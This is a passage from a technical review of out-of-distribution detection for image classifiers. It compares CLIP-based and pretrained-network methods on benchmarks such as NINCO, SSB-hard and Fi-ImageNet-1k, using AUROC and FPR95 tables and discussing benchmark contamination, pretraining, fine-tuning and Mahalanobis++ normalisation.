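| Cars | Near | 68.71 | 71.60 | 83.71 |
| Foods | Near | 91.75 | 91.96 | 97.79 |
| Pets | Near | 84.88 | 90.33 | 95.58 |
| ImageNet-1K vs SSB-hard | Near | 64.69 | 66.36 | – |
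| ImageNet-1K vs NINCO | Near | 74.27 | 76.93 | – |
| ImageNet-1K vs iNaturalist | Far | 94.61 | 97.52 | – |
| ImageNet-1K vs Places | Far | 89.77 | 92.95 | 96.96 |
| ImageNet-1K vs textures | Far | 86.11 | 85.64 | 95.04 |

On the four specialised datasets, EOE's average gain was about a third of the gain from using the true names. Even with the true names, nearly a fifth of the bird pairs were in the wrong order. A name is only useful if CLIP can recognise what it refers to, and CLIP probably cannot reliably tell many of these species apart.

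EOE's advantage on these four datasets also depends on using MCM as the baseline. EOE averages 81.82%, and the maximum logit computed from the known class names alone averages 81.77%. On cars, the maximum logit beats EOE by three points. But EOE has a lower average FPR95, 60.52% against 64.11%, with ID images as the positive group.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD headlines

The near-OOD tests in the EOE results vary widely in difficulty. With the same encoder and scoring function, MCM gets 98.71% when the known set has ten well-separated classes and 64.69% on SSB-hard. Results from the easier test alone can make near-OOD detection look almost solved.

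In their introduction, Cao and colleagues report that EOE lowers FPR95 relative to MCM by 12.68 points for far outliers on ImageNet-1K and by 2.13 points for near outliers, though the second figure comes from ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. Their appendix gives results for ImageNet-1K with SSB-hard and NINCO as the near outliers, where the improvement is 4.25 points. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet-1K's own images, EOE wrongly accepts an average of 30% of the far outliers and 80% of these near ones.

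Another weakness of EOE, which the averages don't show, is that the user has to know whether to expect far, near or closely related outliers, because EOE uses a different language model prompt for each. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and report that using the far-outlier prompt everywhere still beats MCM in most cases. They also note that the language model may not produce useful suggestions for classes it doesn't know, and recommend going back to MCM when that happens.

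### Image background as outliers

LoCoOp, from 2023, uses outliers that are already in the training images. It is a prompt-tuning method, which means it replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors learned from a few labelled images. CLIP's weights do not change. A training photograph of a bus also contains road, sky and buildings, and LoCoOp trains the prompts so that these regions do not match any known class.

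This needs no outside data and no guesses about future outliers, but a road or a patch of sky is a poor substitute for an automobile. Background would probably help mostly with far outliers, such as scenes and textures.

In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared LoCoOp with MCM, ordinary prompt tuning (CoOp) and their own method, LSA. Their tests are harder than those above because the ID images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual versions of the known classes, which the detector should accept. The AUROCs are therefore lower and can only be compared with one another.

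| Method | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 70.07 / 88.99 | 58.11 / 82.56 |
| CoOp | 63.69 / 85.75 | 56.36 / 82.41 |
| LoCoOp | 70.15 / 89.10 | 59.34 / 84.02 |
| LSA | 85.41 / 90.97 | 78.22 / 86.85 |

Ordinary prompt tuning made detection worse than MCM, which uses no training images. Adding the background outliers reversed this loss but improved AUROC over MCM by at most 1.5 points. FPR95 improved more on ImageNet-200, falling by 13 points for far outliers and 6 for near ones. The larger improvement for far outliers fits the expectation that background mostly resembles them.

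LSA fits a normal distribution to CLIP's image embeddings of each known class, draws random points from it, and treats the least probable ones as outliers. It then learns extra prompts to match them. These prompts serve as outlier names, but they are vectors that don't correspond to any words. Since these outliers come from the edges of the known classes, they should be closer to near outliers than a patch of sky is.

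LSA beats LoCoOp by 15 and 19 points on near outliers, but the comparison favours LSA in two ways. LSA estimates each distribution from 500 images per class, far more than a few-shot method normally uses. Lu and colleagues also add the MCM score for near outliers but not for far ones, whereas a deployed detector would need one score for both. On ImageNet-200, LSA without the MCM score keeps most of its lead over LoCoOp, reaching 82.35% on near outliers and 90.97% on far ones.

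### Combining CLIP with trained classifiers

COOkeD uses labelled training images where they exist, so it is not zero-shot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the class probabilities from three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the ID images, CLIP with the known class names, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The detection score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. The method uses no outlier names or images.

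It matters whether the classifiers' probabilities are averaged before or after taking the highest one. Suppose the three classifiers see an automobile, and one gives 0.9 to "pickup truck", another 0.9 to "bus" and the third 0.9 to "streetcar". Averaging their top probabilities gives 0.9, as if the image were familiar. Averaging class by class first leaves no class much above 0.3, which reveals the disagreement. In the paper's tests, averaging the top probabilities was consistently the worst option.

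The next table shows how much each classifier contributes, with AUROCs in percent. The score is MSP, the ordinary network is a fine-tuned ResNet-18, and CLIP uses a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Test | Ordinary network | CLIP, known names | Linear classifier on CLIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 83.16 | 73.99 | 79.90 | 84.32 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 81.25 | 82.19 | 93.30 | 93.75 |
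| ImageNet-1K vs NINCO | 77.66 | 75.06 | 76.92 | 82.22 |
| ImageNet-1K vs iNaturalist | 87.06 | 88.54 | 89.07 | 93.01 |

On ImageNet-1K, the three classifiers are about equally good, and their errors differ enough that combining them gains 4.6 points on NINCO. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the combination is only 1.2 points better than the ordinary network. The combination helps more when the training labels are unreliable. With about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels wrong, the ordinary network falls to 71.56% on this pair and the combination falls to 78.00%. CLIP with class names stays at 73.99% because it never uses the labels.

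A larger CLIP model improved the results considerably. With a ResNet-50 as the ordinary network and entropy as the score, COOkeD reached the following AUROCs.

| ID set | ViT-B/16 encoder, near / far | ViT-L/14 encoder, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.89 / 90.59 | 91.62 / 93.64 |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.09 / 97.72 | 91.87 / 98.47 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.28 / 93.48 | 81.73 / 95.23 |
| Satellite photographs | 92.54 / 99.28 | 95.29 / 99.68 |
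| Textures | 79.40 / 97.86 | 80.93 / 98.50 |

COOkeD's largest gains are on near outliers and unusual kinds of image. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, it beats NegLabel by 27 points on near outliers among satellite photographs but by less than one point on far ones. On ImageNet-1K, it is three points better than NegLabel on near outliers and one point worse on far ones, so a test on far outliers alone would rank NegLabel higher.

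For CIFAR-100, a fairer comparison with outlier exposure uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, as in OpenOOD v1.5. With this network, COOkeD reaches 85.37% on near outliers using the ViT-B/16 encoder and 90.07% using the ViT-L/14 encoder, compared with 88.30% for outlier exposure. COOkeD needs no training outliers, but it has to run a large CLIP model alongside the ResNet-18 for every image.

Of the CLIP-based methods that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested, COOkeD scored highest on SSB-hard and NINCO together, with 81.73% against 77.89% for NegLabel with the same encoder. But CLIP may not be necessary to reach COOkeD's level, since they list 81.36% on the same outliers for SCALE, a post-hoc score applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K.

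## Pretrained models on ImageNet and its near classes

Pretraining also helps on ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and much larger images. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of near outliers, a medium-sized Vision Transformer (ViT-B) pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 95.0% AUROC with the Mahalanobis score. Fort and colleagues got almost the same result, 95.53%, with a network of the same size on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. A ViT-B with the same pretraining reached only 88% and 81% on two harder sets of near outliers.

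### Known objects in older outlier sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) count an image as an outlier for ImageNet-1K only if it shows none of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used outlier sets. In three of the sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of those classes.

Sometimes a whole class overlapped with ImageNet. For instance, Places has a hayfield class, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an image happened to include an object from an ImageNet class. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and many images labelled "striped" in a texture dataset show zebras.

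The table gives the share of images with a known object and shows how cleaning the sets changes the results of EVA02-L, a large and very accurate ViT. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested this model on the full sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. Each EVA02-L result is the best from 21 post-hoc scores. In this section, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ID.

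| Outlier set | Images with a known object (%) | FPR95, full / cleaned | AUROC, full / cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5 | 25.3 / 9.2 | 94.6 / 98.3 |
| Species (plants, animals, fungi) | 57.0 | 40.2 / 15.1 | 88.4 / 97.4 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 / 7.3 | 92.1 / 98.6 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 / 24.0 | 92.7 / 94.4 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 / 9.7 | 94.1 / 98.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 / 12.3 | 95.8 / 96.8 |
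| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 / 4.3 | 98.8 / 99.0 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the known objects count against better networks in particular. In one example, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. A ViT recognises the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counts its confident answer as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as a success.

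But EVA02-L ranks most images that contain known objects as outliers too, perhaps because the known object is often small or partly hidden, while ImageNet's own photographs usually centre on it. For Places, an AUROC of 94.6% overall and 98.3% on the cleaned images implies about 92% on the images that contain known objects. For Species, the same calculation gives about 82%. A detector that treated images with known objects like ordinary ID images would score 50% on them and could reach at most 70% on Places overall. High scores on the uncleaned sets therefore come partly from rejecting images that contain known objects.

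### How NINCO was built

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues started from named classes in existing datasets, including 35 from Species and seven from a food dataset, and collected a few more from the web. They discarded any class that overlapped with ImageNet and inspected every remaining image themselves. They displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

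They dropped images with a visible object from a known class, ambiguous images, and images that did not show the outlier itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

Their rule for class names was strict. ImageNet's orangutan class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species but also the plain word "orangutan", so they did not accept a Sumatran orangutan as an outlier. They did accept the northern elephant seal, because it does not belong to ImageNet's "sea lion" class.

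Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's 64 classes for variety and difficulty rather than at random. An average over these classes is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use.

### Pretraining and scores on NINCO

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the 64 classes. Every network finished its training on ImageNet-1K, and the second column lists any earlier training. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the embedding lies outside the directions in which training embeddings vary most. Relative cosine compares only the direction of an embedding with the directions of the class means.

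| Network | Earlier training | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 87.2 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| BiT | None | 78.0 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 77.9 | 69.8 |
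| BiT | ImageNet-21K | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 88.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| DeiT3-B | None | 85.1 | 81.7 | 66.6 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.7 | 81.1 | 74.9 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
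| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT photographs | 86.8 | 83.6 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 85.0 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.2 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then 12,000 ImageNet classes | 87.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The matched pairs in this table separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture better than the CIFAR experiments did, although the training recipes within a pair may not be identical. With the best score for each network, pretraining on ImageNet-21K added 7.7 points for ViT-B, 7.3 for BiT, 5.6 for ConvNeXt-B and 2.4 for DeiT3-B. ViT and BiT gained about the same amount, unlike on CIFAR.

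Without pretraining, architecture mattered little. Each unpretrained network in the table has a best AUROC between 84.9% and 88.6%, and the ViT is in the middle of that range.

More pretraining data did not always help. The second EfficientNet-B7 learned from 300 million JFT photographs that another network had labelled. It classified ImageNet more accurately than the first, but its best AUROC was two points lower. CLIP pretraining alone gave 89.2%, and further training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes raised this to 92.5%. Training on many labelled object classes therefore seems more useful than training on more images. ImageNet-21K includes some of NINCO's classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that this overlap explained the dataset's advantage.

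No score was best for every network. Mahalanobis worked best with the pretrained ViT-B, where its average FPR95 was 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP. ViM was best with the pretrained BiT and ConvNeXt-B, and relative cosine with DeiT3-B and both CLIP networks. Energy was several points better than MSP for the pretrained ViT-B but more than 15 points worse for the unpretrained ConvNeXt-B. Relative Mahalanobis beat MSP in every row of the table, so it is the safest choice when the best score for a network is unknown.

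Even the best detector, the pretrained ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score, accepted most images from some classes as in-distribution. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders. Most people would also find these two classes difficult. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which resemble burritos.

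The fur seal photographs contain enough information to tell the animals from sea lions. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The ImageNet-1K network therefore either lost the distinguishing features during fine-tuning or kept them in a form that has little effect on the Mahalanobis distance.

### OpenOOD's ImageNet results

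OpenOOD v1.5 averages results over NINCO and SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues tested most of its methods on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. The methods in the table include ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing the energy, and AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each image.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
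| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ASH after AugMix training | 82.16 | 96.05 |

ViM and the nearest-neighbour score were five to seven points better than MSP on far outliers but four to five points worse on near ones. A developer who tested only on far outliers would choose the wrong score for near ones. Although AugMix was not designed for outlier detection, it improved ASH's near-OOD result by four points, more than ASH had improved on MSP.

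Zhang and colleagues also compared three networks built on a ViT-B: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP with class names, and DINOv2, a self-supervised successor to DINO. They left DINOv2's weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near and far outliers. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers, but its results on near outliers were mixed. Zhang and colleagues thought it too early to draw a conclusion about CLIP, since few detection scores at the time were compatible with it.

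Bitterwolf and colleagues got a clearer result on NINCO, where an ordinary ResNet-50 with relative cosine reached 85.5%, compared with 74.9% for zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B and 81.1% with a larger ViT-L.

### Accuracy and detection

Sagar Vaze and colleagues, who created SSB, argued in 2022 that a good classifier of known classes is also good at recognising unknown ones. If they are right, researchers could improve outlier detection largely by training more accurate classifiers.

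The claim that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better holds fairly well for MSP. Across the 26 trained classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, the average FPR95 on NINCO with MSP generally fell as accuracy rose. This is plausibly because MSP depends on how confident the classifier is, and a more accurate classifier can be more confident on ID images without becoming equally confident on outliers.

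Even with MSP, there are large exceptions. The pretrained DeiT3-B is 5.6 points more accurate than the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, but its AUROC is 0.3 points lower. Its FPR95 is better, at 61.8% against 69.5%, so which model is better at detection depends on the measure.

The link between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection mostly disappears when each network uses its best detection score. Pretrained BiT has an accuracy of 82.3% and an FPR95 of 40.7%. Pretrained DeiT3-B is more accurate, at 86.7%, but its FPR95 is higher, at 47.7%. EfficientNet-B7 with JFT has an accuracy of 86.8% and an FPR95 of 55.7%. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, accuracy ranges from 77.7% to 85.1%, but the best FPR95 stays between about 54% and 64%.

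Zhang and colleagues expected transformers to detect outliers better because they classify images more accurately. Their ViT-B and Swin-T transformers both classified over 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.18% for the ResNet-50, but neither had a clear advantage in detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because most scores are designed for convolutional networks. The NINCO results suggest another reason, that these transformers were not pretrained on a larger dataset.

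Accuracy therefore predicts MSP's performance reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the best detection a network can support, which depends more on how it arranges its embeddings. That arrangement can differ greatly between networks with the same accuracy.

### Outliers among ImageNet's own images

SSB-hard and NINCO images did not go through the selection process that produced ImageNet-1K, so a detector might still benefit from small differences in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for outliers inside the ImageNet-1K validation set. Their dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of photographs that the original annotators gave an ImageNet label but that belong to no ImageNet class. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

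The outliers come from ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators separately examined each of these 2,597 images, using a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and examples of the ImageNet classes most likely to be confused with the image. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They accepted an image as an outlier only if they could name its true class and saw no object from an ImageNet class in it.

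The result was 655 outliers from 522 classes. More than half show something closely related to the original label, such as another breed of the same animal. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight trained classifiers, each with 21 post-hoc scores. The table gives each network's best AUROC on four outlier sets and its best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. DINOv2-g and its much larger successor, DINOv3-7B, are frozen networks with a trained linear classifier on top. The other networks, except the ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy is measured against the corrected ReImageNet labels, so it is higher than in the other studies.

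| Network | Accuracy | NINCO | SSB-hard | Places | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 74.2 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2 | 92.8 | 85.9 | 89.9 | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3 | 96.6 | 88.8 | 94.2 | 83.1 | 67.8 |
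| EVA02-L | 91.5 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 89.1 | 92.5 | 83.7 | 93.2 | 77.5 | 68.7 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 90.1 | 96.0 | 85.5 | 95.7 | 81.0 | 64.4 |

EVA02-L has the highest AUROC on both OpenOOD near sets, with 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard. The average, 94.7%, is far above the 82.16% that Zhang and colleagues reported as the best near-OOD result in their 2023 benchmark. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 scores separately for each test set. EVA02-L had also probably trained on many of SSB-hard's classes, which come from ImageNet-21K.

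Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than NINCO. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, EVA02-L accepts 16.9% of NINCO's outliers but 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k's. No trained classifier accepts fewer than 64.4%. With only 655 images, the margin of error on these rates (FPR95) is up to 3.9 points, so the small differences between the best networks could be due to chance, but the gap to NINCO is far too large for that.

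More accurate classifiers hardly improve MSP on this set. From ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, accuracy rises by 6.6 points, but the AUROC of MSP rises only from 71.8% to 74.4%, while the best score's AUROC rises from 74.2% to 84.2%.

People had already mistaken each of these outliers for a known class, so the outliers are hard for reasons that do not depend on any detector. This avoids the circularity of choosing outliers because detectors fail on them.

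However, the trained classifiers may also have learned to accept images from outside the 1,000 classes. ImageNet's training set presumably contains the same kinds of labelling error. If the rate is similar, about 1.3%, around 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images show something outside those classes. A network trained on Denison barbs labelled "electric ray" has been trained to treat them as a known class. Some of the failures on Fi-ImageNet-1k may therefore reflect wrong training labels rather than an inability to detect new classes.

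### Does fine-tuning help or hurt?

Fine-tuning was essential on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. In contrast, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for ImageNet-1K, ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 made detection worse on three of four outlier sets. The paper attributes this to a loss of generality in the embeddings.

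The table gives their AUROCs with the nearest-neighbour score, which they used for this comparison.

| DINOv2 ViT-B | Accuracy | iNaturalist | Places | SUN (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.70 | 98.26 | 88.89 | 91.51 | 91.05 |
| Fine-tuned | 85.96 | 97.65 | 88.21 | 90.21 | 92.66 |

Fine-tuning made little difference with this score. The losses are between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and the gain on textures is larger than any of them, so the average AUROC falls by only 0.25 points. (The paper lists a frozen average of 92.67%, which would make the loss about twice as large, but the four frozen entries average 92.43%.) The average FPR95 improves slightly, from 29.27% to 28.34%.

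Fine-tuning hurt detection more for scores based on the logits. It lowered the average AUROC from 89.41% to 87.31% for MSP, from 89.06% to 84.74% for maximum logit, and from 86.82% to 82.07% for energy. Accuracy rose by more than four points while detection got worse, which is another exception to the rule that more accurate classifiers are better detectors.

Other ways of fine-tuning worked much better, which suggests the problem was the earlier procedure rather than fine-tuning in general. Zhao and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into groups of similar classes and gave each group its own copy of the network's final block. They also trained on blends of images, with milder blending for classes the network already recognised well. These changes raised the average AUROC to 95.89% and cut FPR95 to 17.01%.

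All four outlier sets are mostly far-OOD, and two of them consist of scenes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K mainly trains a network to distinguish objects, so it could well weaken features that describe scenes and strengthen those that separate similar objects. Its effect on detecting near outliers might then be the opposite of its effect on these sets.

The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this idea. Frozen DINOv2-g and the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B both have 89.1% accuracy, but DINOv2-g does 2.6 points better on Places and 2.2 to 3.1 points worse on NINCO, SSB-hard and Fi-ImageNet-1k. DINOv3-7B has the best AUROC of all eight networks on Places but trails the much smaller ViT-B/16 by 2.3 points on SSB-hard. On NINCO, DINOv3-7B is slightly ahead of the ViT-B/16 but behind EVA02-L, which has less than a twentieth of its parameters.

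The fine-tuned networks, unlike the DINO networks, also trained on ImageNet-21K labels, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The better results on near outliers could come from those labels, which would especially help on SSB-hard.

On NINCO, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B reached 74.9%, while a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K reached 89.2%. But unlike the zero-shot version, the fine-tuned network used labelled training data, and it also took larger images, so the 14-point gain is not due to the change in weights alone.

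Running frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 on the same near outliers would directly test whether it is better to leave the model frozen. Zhao and colleagues tested only the frozen version on near outliers and reported a surprisingly low FPR95 of 8.9% on ImageNet-O and NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores, including nearest neighbour, on the larger DINOv2-g, and their lowest FPR95 was 30.6% on ImageNet-O and 29.3% on NINCO. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, the 8.9% is weak evidence for leaving DINOv2 frozen.

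Zhang and colleagues' more favourable result for frozen DINOv2 is easier to reconcile with the other results because they compared DINOv2 to an ImageNet classifier with no extra pretraining. Frozen DINOv2 can beat that classifier and still lose to a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned.

### Mahalanobis++ and uneven embedding lengths

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ corrects for uneven embedding lengths by scaling every embedding to length 1.

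A simplified case shows how length can mislead the original score. Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix, so that the score depends only on ordinary distance. For an embedding of length r and a class mean of length m, with an angle θ between them, the squared distance is

$$\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2=r^2+m^2-2rm\cos\theta$$

Suppose the class mean has length 10. An ID image's embedding has length 16 and points in nearly the same direction as the mean, with cos θ = 0.8, so its squared distance from the mean is 256 + 100 − 256 = 100. An outlier's embedding has length 5 and points in a much less similar direction, with cos θ = 0.5, but its squared distance is only 25 + 100 − 50 = 75. The detector therefore rates the outlier as more typical of the class.

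If both embeddings and the class mean have length 1, the squared distance becomes 2 − 2cos θ. The ID image then gets 0.4 and the outlier gets 1.0, which is the correct order. In practice, the mean of many embeddings of length 1 is a little shorter than 1, but the distance to it still increases with the angle.

Differences in embedding length also distort the covariance, the shared estimate of how much embeddings normally vary. Long embeddings tend to lie far from their class mean, so they inflate this estimate and make the deviations of a short embedding look small by comparison.

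Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a failure that may have the same cause. They tested detectors on artificial images that should be easy to reject, such as the plain black, white and grey ones that a broken or covered camera might produce. A ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted all the plain images with the Mahalanobis score, but rejected them all with a score that used only the direction of the embedding. The pretrained ViT rejected them with either score.

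Fi-ImageNet-1k provides a near-OOD test of Mahalanobis++. The table gives the AUROCs from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who also applied the Mahalanobis++ correction to relative Mahalanobis.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 74.1 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.4 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
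| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 81.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| EVA02-L | 83.3 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 74.4 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 70.8 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 |

Normalisation raised the Mahalanobis result by 2.7 points on average. It helped most with ResNet-50 and DINOv3-7B, where the original score was weakest, and slightly lowered the result for ViT-B/16, whose embeddings apparently didn't need correcting. It added only 0.7 points on average to relative Mahalanobis, perhaps because subtracting the distance to the background already removes part of the effect of embedding length.

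Relative Mahalanobis improved detection with DINOv3-7B by 9.2 points, more than normalisation did. It had similarly improved Ren and colleagues' ViT before fine-tuning. DINOv2-g gained only one point from it, so not every frozen network benefits as much.

### Names for near classes

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight image-text models, including CLIP and newer models of the same type. Using only the names of the known classes, the models averaged an FPR95 of 77.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, even with the best of seven detection scores chosen for each model. These models never trained on ImageNet's labels, so wrong training labels cannot be the only reason the dataset is difficult.

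They then added outlier names using NegLabel's scoring rule. One list came from WordNet, as in the original method. They made another by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which produced about 19,600 names. The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight models.

| Outlier names | NINCO | SSB-hard | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 44.9 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 58.6 |
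| Both lists | 40.7 | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| True names | 5.3 | 22.9 | 13.8 |

The GPT-5.4 list included close relatives of ImageNet classes that NegLabel's WordNet list often lacks, and it cut FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by 16 points. It did worse than the WordNet list on NINCO, where some outliers are less closely related to any ImageNet class. Combining the two lists worked best on NINCO and SSB-hard.

With generated names, the best image-text model had an FPR95 of about 51% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 64.4% for the best trained classifier. But on NINCO, every trained classifier except ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 32.0% or lower, while the image-text models averaged 40.7% with both lists.

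Wrong labels in ImageNet's training set could explain this reversal, because they would affect only the trained classifiers. The comparison may also favour the GPT-5.4 list, since the annotators used descriptions from the same model and kept only images they could name.

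## Whether pretraining had already covered the unseen classes

Automobiles are a new class for a CIFAR-100 classifier, but probably not for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That dataset has labelled photographs of cars, horses and most of CIFAR-10's other classes, and a network pretrained on it learns to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 replaces the output layer, which removes the "automobile" label, but the features that identified automobiles may remain. The detector would then be using features learned from labelled examples of a supposedly unseen class.

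Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the objection that pretraining may already have covered the unseen classes to Dan Hendrycks and others, who raised it in 2022 about CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) extends it to outlier sets taken from ImageNet-21K, and to the specialised bird, car and aircraft datasets, which are so small that researchers often have to start from an ImageNet network. The objection clearly applies to SSB-hard, since all its classes come from ImageNet-21K. The web images used to train CLIP probably show nearly every common object.

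OpenOOD v1.5 does not allow training and test outliers to share classes, and pretraining on ImageNet-21K would often break that rule if its images counted as training outliers. But pretraining is weaker help than outlier exposure because it doesn't identify which classes will later be outliers, and fine-tuning can undo what the network learned, as it may have done with NINCO's fur seals.

### NINCO classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

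If prior exposure explains the benefit of pretraining, the benefit should be larger for outlier classes that ImageNet-21K contains. Bitterwolf and colleagues divided NINCO's 64 classes into 55 that overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine that do not, and saw no substantial difference between the two groups in how much pretraining helped.

Their tables include six architectures both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining: ViT-B, SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B, ConvNeXt-B, BiT and EfficientNetV2-M. The table below shows the average FPR95 across these six, again with ID images as the positive group. The last row uses the best score for each combination of network and group of classes.

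| Score | Nine classes outside ImageNet-21K, no pretraining / pretrained | 55 classes inside, no pretraining / pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.9 / 63.8 | 68.8 / 53.7 |
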